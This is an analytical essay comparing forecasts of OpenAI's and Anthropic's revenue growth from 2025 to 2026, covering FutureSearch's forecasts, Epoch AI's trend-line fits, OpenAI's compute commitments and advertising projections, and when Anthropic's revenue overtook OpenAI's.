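FutureSearch has raised its median forecast for OpenAI's revenue in mid-2027 several times. The table compares each forecast with OpenAI's latest known run rate, in billions of dollars. The last column gives the yearly growth factor needed to get from the run rate to the forecast.

| Forecast date | Latest run rate | Median for mid-2027 | Implied yearly growth |
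|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 8 | 39 | 2.0× |
| June 10, 2026 | 25 | 42 | 1.6× |
| August 20, 2026 | over 40 | 64.5 | 1.7× |
| August 29, 2026 | over 40 | 66 | 1.7× |
| October 16, 2026 | 50 | 92 | 2.3× |
| November 14, 2026 | 50 | 95 | 2.4× |

In June, after several months of nearly flat revenue, FutureSearch expected slow growth, and in October, after an exceptional summer, it expected fast growth. Its forecast roughly followed the latest revenue figures, and changing the growth rate as well made the swings larger. A forecast that examined each product might have changed less from month to month.

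The November forecast has an 80% range of $64 billion to $145 billion. Its median is above the top of the 2025 range and almost equals the total in the scenario's table, a total FutureSearch had once considered very unlikely.

These figures are net, because FutureSearch starts from the run rate of about $50 billion at the end of September, which includes only OpenAI's share of sales made through partners. The 2025 forecasts are roughly net too, because they start from OpenAI's own revenue figures. Gross and net revenue could differ a lot for some products. For example, FutureSearch thought in 2025 that Microsoft might keep as much as 80% of the API revenue that came through its cloud. Anthropic's $81 billion is gross, so comparing it directly with the $100 billion scenario makes Anthropic look somewhat closer to that total than it is.

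FutureSearch arrived at $95 billion by estimating that OpenAI would end 2026 with a run rate of $63 billion to $68 billion, then grow 20% to 25% in each of the next two quarters. The estimate for the end of 2026 relied partly on a target that OpenAI had given in October. *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) presented that target as an attempt to calm investors. FutureSearch also cited a nearly identical forecasting question with the same answer, but forecasts this similar are weak evidence for each other.

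The estimate for the end of the year now looks too high. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported that the run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November and that customers hadn't increased their spending. If the run rate stays there through December, applying FutureSearch's growth rates gives $72 billion to $78 billion by mid-2027, which is at or below the 25th percentile of FutureSearch's November forecast. Reaching $95 billion would take 38% growth each quarter.

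### Products and trend lines compared

A simple trend line would have predicted OpenAI's total better than FutureSearch's 2025 median did. FutureSearch estimated that OpenAI had a run rate of $8 billion in March 2025 and was tripling its revenue every year. At that rate, the run rate would reach $50 billion at the end of November 2026, which matches OpenAI's actual figure, and $95 billion in mid-2027.

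The exact match is partly luck. The same line gives $42 billion for the end of September, when OpenAI already had about $50 billion. A forecaster who used 2.5, the lower end of OpenAI's growth factor in 2024, would have projected $63 billion for mid-2027 instead of $95 billion.

FutureSearch's median was too low largely because it assumed that competition would slow OpenAI's growth. It correctly expected Anthropic and others to take customers from OpenAI, whose share of business spending on AI fell from about 50% in 2023 to between 27% and 29% in early 2026. But listing the threats to OpenAI gave FutureSearch little information about total spending, which rose so quickly that OpenAI's revenue still grew.

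The product breakdown was more useful for predicting where growth would come from, which could not be determined from OpenAI's total revenue. FutureSearch expected consumer subscriptions to become a smaller part of the total, and it thought customers might pay a lot to automate software engineering.

Knowing which products a lab sells also helps in estimating compute, because some cost much more to serve than others. FutureSearch estimated that in June 2024, OpenAI spent about 25 cents on computing to serve each dollar of API sales. Randaly put the figure for the whole company in 2024 at about 50 cents, including the cost of free users. If API sales grow faster than the rest and keep that margin, a lab has more money left for research at the same total revenue. Price competition could remove this advantage. OpenAI's price for input text to GPT-5.6 was half of Anthropic's, and a lab that halves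 its prices without lowering its costs needs twice as much compute per dollar of revenue.

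## OpenAI's commitments and its own revenue projections

OpenAI signs contracts for computing capacity based on its own revenue forecasts, so it has more to lose from a wrong forecast than FutureSearch does. By November 2025 it had announced about $1.4 trillion in commitments, while its revenue was about $13 billion a year. It has since given investors several new figures for compute and revenue, which cover different periods and count different things.

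### Altman's answer

Brad Gerstner, an investor who hosts the podcast BG2, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how a company with $13 billion of revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). He called the spending a "forward bet" that revenue would keep growing steeply. Besides ChatGPT, he expected income from selling cloud computing, from a consumer device and from AI that automates science. When Gerstner mentioned estimates of $100 billion a year in 2028 or 2029, Altman suggested 2027.

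Altman's first answer was right only about OpenAI's run rate, which passed $20 billion by the end of 2025; revenue for the whole year was about $13 billion. His second answer had OpenAI reaching $100 billion two years earlier than the 2029 date in its internal documents from 2024, according to The Daily Upside. An aside on a podcast is weak evidence of what OpenAI was planning for, though, and the projections the company gave investors three months later were lower.

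Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who was also on the podcast, said OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so he had a reason to be generous. Altman acknowledged that the bet could fail, because OpenAI's revenue might fall short if it couldn't get enough computing capacity.

### From $1.4 trillion to $750 billion

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 and that its 2030 revenue would exceed $280 billion (Ghaffary, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, 2026). By September, it expected to spend roughly $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from $665 billion earlier in the year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

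| Date of report | Amount | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Stated commitments for AI infrastructure | "The coming years" |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Planned spending | By 2030 |
| Early 2026 | $665 billion | Forecast compute spending | Through 2030 |
| September 2026 | $750 billion | Forecast compute spending | Through 2030 |

Only the $1.4 trillion figure covers commitments. The others are forecasts of what OpenAI will pay, whether or not it has signed contracts. But Parekh lists the $750 billion forecast as committed money and compares it with a count of Anthropic's announced deals, so the comparison can't show which lab has promised to pay more.

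A single spending plan could produce both the $1.4 trillion and the $600 billion figures, so the drop from one to the other is not necessarily a cut. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, as its president testified, and 45% more each year after that, its total spending from 2026 would reach about $600 billion by the end of 2030 and just under $1.4 trillion by the end of 2032.

The larger figure may also include construction costs that other companies pay first. OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Parekh estimates that building a gigawatt costs $50 billion or more, or at least $1.5 trillion for all 30. Cloud companies and other owners would pay much of that up front, and OpenAI would repay them through rent, partly after 2030.

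The totals are also consistent with a real cut in OpenAI's plans over the winter. Its plans grew by 13% during 2026, from $665 billion to $750 billion, based on the two figures that are closest to comparable.

### How fast OpenAI expected to grow

Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue run rate grew by a factor of 3.2 a year between the end of 2023 and August 2025. OpenAI's projections and Altman's remark about 2027 all implied slower growth. The table shows the average yearly growth factor needed to reach each target from revenue at the time.

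| Projection | Starting revenue | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 documents: $100 billion in 2029 | $4 billion in 2024 | 1.9 |
| Altman, November 2025: $100 billion in 2027 | $13 billion in 2025 | 2.8 |
| Late 2025 forecast: $100 billion in 2028 or 2029 | $13 billion in 2025 | 2.0 or 1.7 |
| February 2026: $284 billion in 2030 | $13 billion in 2025 | 1.9 |

The Information reported the exact figure for OpenAI's 2030 revenue projection, $284 billion. Constant exponential growth of 3.2 times a year from $13 billion would instead give $4.4 trillion in 2030, about 15 times OpenAI's projection.

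OpenAI also expected growth to slow within the forecast period. gentic.news' *OpenAI's Meteoric Rise* (2026) reports that OpenAI projected revenue of $30 billion for 2026 and $62 billion for 2027. Revenue would grow by a factor of 2.3 in 2026, 2.1 in 2027, and an average of 1.7 a year from then until 2030. The article is machine-written and a poor source for the 2027 figure. But Understanding AI also reported the $30 billion projection, and even without the 2027 figure, growth slows to an average factor of 1.75 a year after 2026.

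OpenAI expected its revenue to grow by more dollars each year, even as its percentage growth slowed. It expected to add $17 billion in 2026, $32 billion in 2027, and an average of $74 billion a year after that.

OpenAI's revenue target for 2030 is consistent with its plan for 30 gigawatts. From 2023 to 2025, the company had about $10 billion of annualized revenue for each gigawatt it used. At that rate, 30 gigawatts would bring in about $300 billion a year. This consistency doesn't show that customers will want to buy that much.

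### Commitments and the revenue that has to cover them

OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments is 108 times its 2025 revenue of $13 billion, but this compares many years of payments with one year of revenue. If the payments run from 2026 to 2032, they average $200 billion a year, or 15 times 2025 revenue. Even this multiple overstates the burden, because most of the payments would fall in later years, when OpenAI expects to earn much more.

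A better comparison is between each year's compute spending and that year's expected revenue. OpenAI's yearly spending plan isn't public, so the table assumes $50 billion in 2026 and steady growth that brings the five-year total to $600 billion or $750 billion. Revenue follows the February projections, with steady growth between 2027 and 2030. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the multiples are compute spending divided by revenue.

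| Year | Projected revenue | Compute, $600 billion plan | Multiple | Compute, $750 billion plan | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 50 | 1.7 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 2027 | 62 | 73 | 1.2 | 79 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 103 | 105 | 1.0 | 123 | 1.2 |
| 2029 | 171 | 152 | 0.9 | 194 | 1.1 |
| 2030 | 284 | 221 | 0.8 | 304 | 1.1 |
| Total | 650 | 600 | 0.9 | 750 | 1.2 |

Under the February plan, revenue overtakes compute spending in 2029. Under the $750 billion plan with the same revenue, it does not do so before 2031. To justify the extra spending, OpenAI would need a higher revenue forecast or investors willing to cover the difference for longer. If compute took only 60% of revenue, as in the earlier example of a $100 billion cluster, $750 billion of compute would require $1.25 trillion of revenue over the five years.

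The early years could be harder to fund than the table suggests. OpenAI forecasts that its capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would require 2.5-fold growth each year. Reaching 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would then require only about 1.4-fold growth each year. If spending follows capacity, more of it will fall in 2027 and 2028, before most of the projected revenue comes in.

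Comparing payments with future revenue also has a weakness, because customers haven't promised that revenue. If OpenAI's revenue were $35 billion in 2026 and then grew 50% a year instead of following the company's projections, it would total about $460 billion from 2026 through 2030. That is $290 billion less than the $750 billion compute bill, and OpenAI would also have to pay its staff.

How much a revenue shortfall would hurt OpenAI depends on which contracts it could delay or renegotiate. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* suggested that a shortfall might force OpenAI to rethink its deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Those suppliers would then lose sales they expected.

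### The record of other large companies

In *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's late 2025 forecast with the past revenue growth of American companies. According to The Decoder, it found that only seven companies in fifty years had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and Google took ten. OpenAI forecast that it would take about three years.

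Growing revenue tenfold in seven years requires an average growth factor of 1.4 a year, and doing it in three years requires 2.2. Many companies that grew quickly to $10 billion in annual revenue never got close to $100 billion, such as the drugmaker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, which have yet to pass $40 billion. Epoch AI's comparison is more useful than FutureSearch's list of five successful companies because it includes companies that stalled.

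But the AI labs had already departed from the usual pattern. In a passage that You and Bye quote, the technology newsletter Exponential View observed that growth at traditional software companies spikes and then levels off within a year or two after they find a product that customers want. OpenAI and Anthropic were still more than doubling their revenue each year, even with revenue in the many billions.

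Anthropic may soon break the record that Epoch AI described. At its autumn pace, its revenue would reach about $150 billion in 2027, up from roughly $4.5 billion in 2025. The difference from Tesla and Meta is too large to be explained by recording revenue gross. The growth of earlier companies was therefore a poor reason to rule out revenue of $100 billion by 2028.

The growth of earlier companies is a stronger reason to doubt the end of OpenAI's forecast. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow 1.7-fold a year from $62 billion to $284 billion, faster than Tesla's or Meta's grew when those companies were much smaller. You and Bye describe a more ordinary course, in which growth slows from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20% or 30% of mature technology companies. OpenAI instead projected growth of well over 50% a year until the end of the decade.

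### A third of revenue from advertising

OpenAI expects advertising to provide much of that later growth. The table compares the yearly ad projections Axios reported with the total revenue projected in February, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Advertising | Growth | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5 | – | 8% |
| 2027 | 11 | 4.4× | 18% |
| 2028 | 25 | 2.3× | 24% |
| 2029 | 53 | 2.1× | 31% |
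| 2030 | 100 | 1.9× | 35% |

The shares for 2028 and 2029 are rough because they rely on interpolated totals. Between 2027 and 2030, advertising accounts for $89 billion of the $222 billion increase in yearly revenue, or 40%.

The projection assumes 2.75 billion people will use OpenAI's products every week by 2030. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the audience would have to grow about 3.4 times. Advertising revenue would grow 40 times between 2026 and 2030, so revenue per user would have to grow roughly 12 times. The 2030 target is about $36 per weekly user per year. That is modest per person, but OpenAI would have to earn it across an audience nearly as large as Instagram's 3 billion monthly users.

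Advertising could be especially valuable to OpenAI because the company already pays for the compute that free users consume. Showing them ads brings in money without requiring a new model or many more chips. But adding nearly two billion users would raise the company's compute costs, and if the ads sold poorly, they would cover little of the increase.

Ad revenue is probably well behind plan in its first year. It reached a $1 billion run rate in late August, and even if it had been at that rate since January, the total by then would have been less than $0.7 billion. To reach $2.5 billion for the year, it would need an average run rate of at least $5.5 billion from September to December.

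This shortfall hardly affects OpenAI's total revenue for 2026, but a similar one in 2030 would have a large effect. If advertising brought in $25 billion that year instead of $100 billion, total revenue would be about $209 billion, less than the cost of compute under either plan in the earlier table.

Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, advised OpenAI to stop giving investors such long-range forecasts because few people could take them seriously. He cited Jim Chanos, an investor well known for his skepticism, who had suggested the projections might be "just guesses". That may be a fair description of the forecast for 2030 advertising revenue, which OpenAI made within months of its first ad tests. But its forecast for total revenue in 2026 has turned out to be too low.

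### Third-quarter losses and a flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

Other reports give the third-quarter loss as $13.5 billion. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Stock pay is a cost to shareholders, but it doesn't use cash that could pay for compute.

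The margin improved even though costs rose by more than revenue. Adding the adjusted loss to revenue gives operating costs of $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third, an increase of $4.1 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. If both kept rising by those amounts, the loss would grow every quarter even as the margin improved.

OpenAI's revenue then stayed flat for two months, leaving its run rate at about $50 billion, about 20% below what the company had expected, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. Shortly before the shortfall, the company had restated its run rate as $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier.

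OpenAI is ahead of its February revenue plan. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18%, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first quarter. If the fourth quarter matches a $50 billion run rate, 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion, compared with the $30 billion OpenAI projected. Revenue of $62 billion in 2027 would require the run rate to grow about 1.5-fold during the year, to $76 billion. The $100 billion that Altman suggested would require it to grow 3.5-fold, to about $175 billion.

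The months of flat revenue therefore threaten the larger compute plan more than the smaller one. OpenAI had raised its spending forecast to $750 billion by September, during a summer of unusually fast growth. If revenue stays at an annual rate of $50 billion throughout 2027, the year's total will be only $15 billion higher than in 2026, while compute spending under the plan rises by about $29 billion.

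OpenAI has enough money to get through a slow year. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. With flat revenue and no change in other costs, it would burn nearly $60 billion in 2027. If the whole $130 billion is available to spend, it would last a little over two years at that rate. But the compute plan runs to 2030 and its largest bills come at the end, so OpenAI will have to raise more money from investors well before then.

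OpenAI has found it harder to raise money from investors. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock-market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wanted. PitchBook (2026) had warned that a later listing would leave private investors to fund another year of OpenAI's compute costs.

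OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and becoming more diversified. It told Forlini that the run rate of its business sales had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was expanding quickly. It also pointed to new cybersecurity products. But the doubling happened before the two flat months, so it doesn't explain why total revenue then stopped growing. Landymore reports that insiders largely blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. A better model could restore growth quickly, whereas many of the data centers in OpenAI's plan will take years to build.

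## Epoch AI's trend fits: constant or slowing growth

OpenAI projected that its growth would slow every year to 2030. Outside forecasters rarely see a lab's plans, so they measure its past growth and then judge how much of it will continue. In 2025, Epoch AI measured OpenAI's past growth. In February 2026, it forecast when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's, and Anthropic did so more than four months before the forecast date.

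### Fitting a growth rate

If revenue multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the revenue figures then lie on a straight line:

ln *R*(*t*) = ln *R₀* + *g* × *t*

Here *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, though the earlier formula for compute used *g* for the factor itself. A company that triples its revenue every year has *g* = ln 3, or about 1.10.

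To estimate *g*, a forecaster fits a least-squares line to the natural logarithms of the reported run rates over time. The slope of the line is *g*, and *e*^*g* is the yearly growth factor. Because of the logarithms, a 10% error in a $1 billion figure counts as much as a 10% error in a $50 billion figure.

OpenAI's run rate grew from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, 1.58 years later. These two points give a rough annual growth rate of ln(13/2)/1.58 = 1.87/1.58 = 1.18 in log terms, or about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI also used the figures in between and got 3.2 times a year.

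### One growth rate or two

A single growth rate is misleading if growth sped up or slowed down partway through. Epoch AI therefore compared two models of OpenAI's revenue since March 2023, one with a constant growth rate and one whose rate changes once, at a date chosen to fit the data.

The bent line always fits at least as well, because it can bend by zero. To decide whether the improvement was worth the added complexity, Epoch's researchers used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

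BIC = *q* × ln *n* − 2 × ln *L*

In this formula, *q* is the number of estimated quantities in the model, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is how likely the data are under the best-fitting version of the model. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. The bent line has two more estimated quantities than the straight line, a second growth rate and the date of the bend. With 20 data points, its BIC is lower only if its *L* is more than 20 times that of the straight line.

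For OpenAI, slowing growth fit the data better than constant growth. Revenue grew 13.8x per year from March to December 2023, then 3.2x per year until August 2025.

The growth rate of 3.2x per year predicted OpenAI's revenue well over the next year. Extrapolating from $13 billion in August 2025 gives $21 billion for the end of 2025, $42 billion for the end of July 2026 and $50 billion for the end of September 2026. OpenAI reported over $20 billion, over $40 billion and about $50 billion for those dates.

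OpenAI's revenue rose less smoothly than those three matches suggest. In April 2026 OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, while the line gives $28 billion. Revenue caught up over the summer and then stopped rising. By the end of November the line had reached $61 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI had expected, but the run rate was still about $50 billion.

### When Anthropic would pass OpenAI

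For the February 2026 forecast, Epoch AI fitted one line to each lab's revenue, starting when the lab first reported $1 billion of annualized revenue. In these fits, OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year (90% interval: 3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's 10-fold (8 to 12).

The lines met in August 2026, at about $43 billion. If *O* and *A* are the two labs' revenues on some starting date, the time until they meet is

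*t* = ln(*O*/*A*) / (*g*ᴀ − *g*ₒ)

where *g*ᴀ and *g*ₒ are the growth rates of Anthropic and OpenAI. Working backwards from a meeting at the start of August puts the fitted lines at about $21 billion for OpenAI and $11 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's reported run rate at that time was $9 billion. Starting from $9 billion and keeping both growth rates moves the crossing to mid-October.

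Anthropic was below its trend line because it had recently grown more slowly. When Epoch AI allowed a bend in the line, the best fit put it in July 2025, with revenue growing 7 times a year afterward. The likelihood ratio was 7 to 1 in favor of the bend, which Epoch's researchers considered weak evidence of a slowdown. Anthropic's reported run rate grew at the same pace, from $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, to $9 billion by the end of the year. At that pace, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in December 2026.

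Epoch AI called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", and both labs' plans for 2026 implied slower growth. One reader expected revenue to grow 3 to 5 times and thought Anthropic would be lucky to catch up with OpenAI by the end of the year.

### What the intervals leave out

The 90% interval for the crossing ran from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI warned that its intervals reflect only statistical noise in the data and are not complete forecasts.

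To calculate the 2025 intervals, Epoch AI drew 5,000 random samples from the revenue figures, allowing the same figure to appear more than once, and fitted the model to each sample. The spread of the results gives the intervals, which measure how much the estimates depend on which figures the press happened to report. Because every sample comes from the same past months, the intervals can't reflect later changes in growth.

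In 2023, for example, OpenAI's revenue grew at an estimated 13.8 times a year, with a 90% interval of 9.5 to 20. A forecaster who extended that rate from $2 billion at the end of 2023 would have predicted $128 billion for August 2025, about ten times the actual figure. Even the bottom of the interval gives $71 billion.

The intervals can be too narrow even when growth hardly changes. The two estimates for OpenAI, 3.2 in 2025 and 3.4 in 2026, came from overlapping data. Yet 3.2 lies outside the 2026 interval, and 3.4 is at the upper end of the 2025 interval (3.0 to 3.4). Moving the start date and adding a few months of data was enough to shift the estimate that far.

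Successive run rates also aren't independent. Most of the customers who paid in June were already paying in May, so a good month tends to raise the run rate for several months after it. Twenty run rates therefore contain less information than twenty independent measurements, and a method that treats them as independent will make the growth rate look more certain than it is.

### The actual crossing

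SaaStr, a publication about the software business, dated Anthropic's passing OpenAI in revenue to April 2026, when both labs released figures within days of each other. Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion and OpenAI's was $24 billion.

Anthropic had probably passed OpenAI a few weeks earlier. In February, its run rate was $14 billion, according to Augment Pulse, and OpenAI's was just over $25 billion. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate from then until the end of March, it passed OpenAI in March. March is inside Epoch's interval but close to its early end, and the labs met at about $25 billion instead of $43 billion.

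The date when Anthropic passed OpenAI could move by some weeks because the labs count cloud sales differently. OpenAI was still ahead in the first quarter, with $5.7 billion against about $4.7 billion. Anthropic's lead at the start of April would disappear if its cloud partners' share were 20% of its revenue. In the second quarter, Anthropic booked $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, a gap too large for the difference in counting to matter, since the partners' share would have to be 42% to close it.

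Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come closer than most. In December 2025 he thought Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome, according to an interview quoted by Fortune (2026).

The model the BIC favored, with 7-fold annual growth, put the crossing nine months too late, while the simpler 10-fold line was a little over four months late. Anthropic's growth did slow in late 2025, as the BIC indicated, but that slowdown did not predict early 2026, when the run rate more than tripled in a quarter. The 10-fold line was much more accurate over a longer period. It was a third too low at the end of March, at about $20 billion, but reached $76 billion by the end of October, when Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion.

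### Two growth curves

A constant exponential continues the fitted line into the future:

*R*(*t*) = *R₀* × *e*^(*g* × *t*)

In a slowing growth curve, the growth rate itself shrinks. Suppose it starts at *g* and falls by the same proportion every year, so that after *t* years it is *g* × *e*^(−*k* × *t*). Adding up this shrinking rate from year 0 to year *t* gives the total rise in the logarithm of revenue, and therefore

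*R*(*t*) = *R₀* × exp[(*g*/*k*) × (1 − *e*^(−*k* × *t*))]

Statisticians call this a Gompertz curve. When *k* is close to zero, it is almost the same as the constant exponential. When *k* is positive, the term *e*^(−*k* × *t*) shrinks toward zero as *t* grows, so revenue approaches a ceiling of *R₀* × *e*^(*g*/*k*).

In August 2026 the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion. Both curves in the table start from that figure, with an initial growth rate of ln 3. In the slowing curve the growth rate halves every year, so *k* is ln 2, or 0.69. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

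| Time after August 2026 | Constant exponential | Slowing growth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 138 | 135 |
| 6 months | 182 | 167 |
| 1 year | 315 | 232 |
| 2 years | 945 | 345 |
| 3 years | 2,835 | 420 |
| Ceiling | none | 512 |

The slowing curve multiplies revenue by 2.2 in the first year, not by 3, because its growth rate starts to fall immediately. After two years, the constant exponential is 2.7 times as high. If the labs spent 60% of their revenue on compute, their combined compute spending at that point would be $567 billion a year under the constant exponential and $207 billion under the slowing curve.

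The ceiling depends heavily on *k*. If the growth rate took two years to halve instead of one, revenue after two years would be $512 billion instead of $345 billion, but the ceiling would rise from about $0.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion. The ceiling appears because the formula lets growth fall to zero, and nobody has measured a market limit at either figure.

Growth can also slow without reaching a ceiling. You and Bye describe a path on which annual revenue growth slows from tripling to doubling to 50%. If each stage lasts one year, starting in August 2026, combined revenue reaches $630 billion after two years and $945 billion after three, a year later than under constant exponential growth.

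Past revenue is a poor guide to which of these curves is right. Epoch's fits had an R² of 0.99 for OpenAI and 0.98 for Anthropic, where 1 would mean every point lies exactly on the line. But a straight line also fits slowing growth closely. A line fitted to quarterly points from the first two years of the slowing curve in the table has an R² of 0.96, although the growth rate falls by 75% over that time.

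As of August 2026, the labs' combined revenue growth had sped up each year since 2024. Fitting the formula to it gives a negative *k*, which means growth that keeps accelerating. A forecaster who expected a slowdown therefore had to choose a value for *k* based on other evidence, such as the history of other industries.

### New markets or saturation

You and Bye set out the arguments for both kinds of growth that month, in an Epoch newsletter that gives its writers' own views.

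Epoch AI first considered why growth might slow. AI companies may run out of easy technical improvements, their products may mature, and most of the people who would use AI may already be using it. Sales of new products tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off as the market fills up. OpenAI's early history fits this pattern. It earned $28 million in 2022 and passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023 after launching ChatGPT, and its growth then slowed to about 3x a year.

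Coding agents may have set off a similar burst. You and Bye suggest that these agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If that explains the unusually fast growth of early 2026, that growth could end quickly once most programmers have adopted the agents.

But several S-curves in a row can look like one long exponential. If each new capability opens a market ten times as large as the last, and a new capability arrives every two years, total revenue grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year on average, even though each market fills up. If one arrives only every four years, the average factor drops to 1.8. A forecast of constant growth therefore assumes that new markets keep arriving at the same rate and keep getting larger. You and Bye mention agents that carry out large projects and agents that do office work outside coding as possible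 next steps.

They framed the disagreement as being about progress and diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology to more users, and it usually slows after a few years. If people are still catching up with what AI can already do, growth will slow as they finish, but if each improvement in AI starts its own wave of adoption, growth can continue for as long as the improvements do.

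Constant growth has to end eventually. The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, about a thousandth of the world economy. If it kept tripling every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye used this extrapolation, which they didn't consider a reasonable forecast, to show that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy. Each further year of tripling is therefore evidence that AI will transform the economy.

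### Revenue after August 2026

Growth slowed almost immediately after You and Bye wrote. The table shows the labs' combined run rate in billions of dollars and each period's growth as a yearly factor. The figures up to August are from You and Bye. The last row is the sum of Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion. The OpenAI figure is a correction of an earlier report of $70 billion.

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth at a yearly pace |
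|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.1 to 6.5 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 6.5 to 30 | 4.7× |
| January–March 2026 | 30 to 55 | 11× |
| April–July 2026 | 55 to 105 | 7× |
| August–October 2026 | 105 to 131 | 2.4× |

Even before the autumn figures, You and Bye had noticed that growth might be slowing within 2026, but they warned against taking trends over such short periods literally. The autumn figures make the slowdown much clearer. Combined revenue is $131 billion, below the $138 billion and $135 billion that the two curves give for that date.

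The reported figures don't help much in choosing between the curves, which differ by only $3 billion after three months, less than the rounding in those figures. Both curves also assume an initial growth rate of 3 times a year, but combined revenue was growing more slowly than that from the start. The difference should be large enough to see by August 2027, when it reaches $83 billion.

A slowing curve fitted only to the last two rows would be far more pessimistic. The growth rate fell by more than half between them, and if it kept falling that quickly, combined revenue would level off at about $165 billion. The same formula fitted to data ending three months earlier, in August, would have given the opposite but also absurd forecast that growth would accelerate forever.

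The monthly figures are even more erratic. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion in three months, with most of the increase in the last month. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that October alone added $10 billion, which implies a run rate of $71 billion at the end of September.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September | 65 to 71 (1.7× a year) | 40 to 50 (3.8×) | 105 to 121 (2.3×) |
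| October | 71 to 81 (4.9×) | flat at 50 (1.0×) | 121 to 131 (2.6×) |

In mid-October, Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that Anthropic's revenue had barely grown between July and September. He was roughly right about those months, but Anthropic was growing quickly again by the time he published. OpenAI, by contrast, grew strongly in the summer and stayed flat in the autumn. The two labs' combined growth rate hardly changed, which suggests that much of the movement in each lab's revenue came from customers switching between them.

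Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave a similar explanation: customers had disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and summer may be a slow season for AI use. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the October figure, published two weeks later, supports that prediction.

Competition can explain why the two labs' combined growth slowed from 7x to 2.4x a year only if customers went to other companies. Some did, and Forlini reports that Google's newest model, Neon, has been gaining market share since late November, but that is too late to explain the slowdown in August.

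SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) gives more direct evidence of saturation among the heaviest users. It describes data from the business payments company Ramp on more than 85,000 American businesses. Spending by the 1% that spend most on AI peaked in July. Large customers matter a great deal to the labs. According to EconoTimes, about 250 of them each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over twelve months. But the Ramp data cover the same weak quarter as Anthropic's own results, so they can't show whether the top 1% started spending more again in October.

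Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The increase in dollars fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, whereas under constant exponential growth it would have risen. Price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million, which explains less than half of the $1.4 billion decline.

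OpenAI made up the difference. Its booked revenue and Anthropic's together rose by $7.9 billion in the second quarter and $8.7 billion in the third, though the third-quarter increase would have had to be much larger to maintain the earlier percentage growth.

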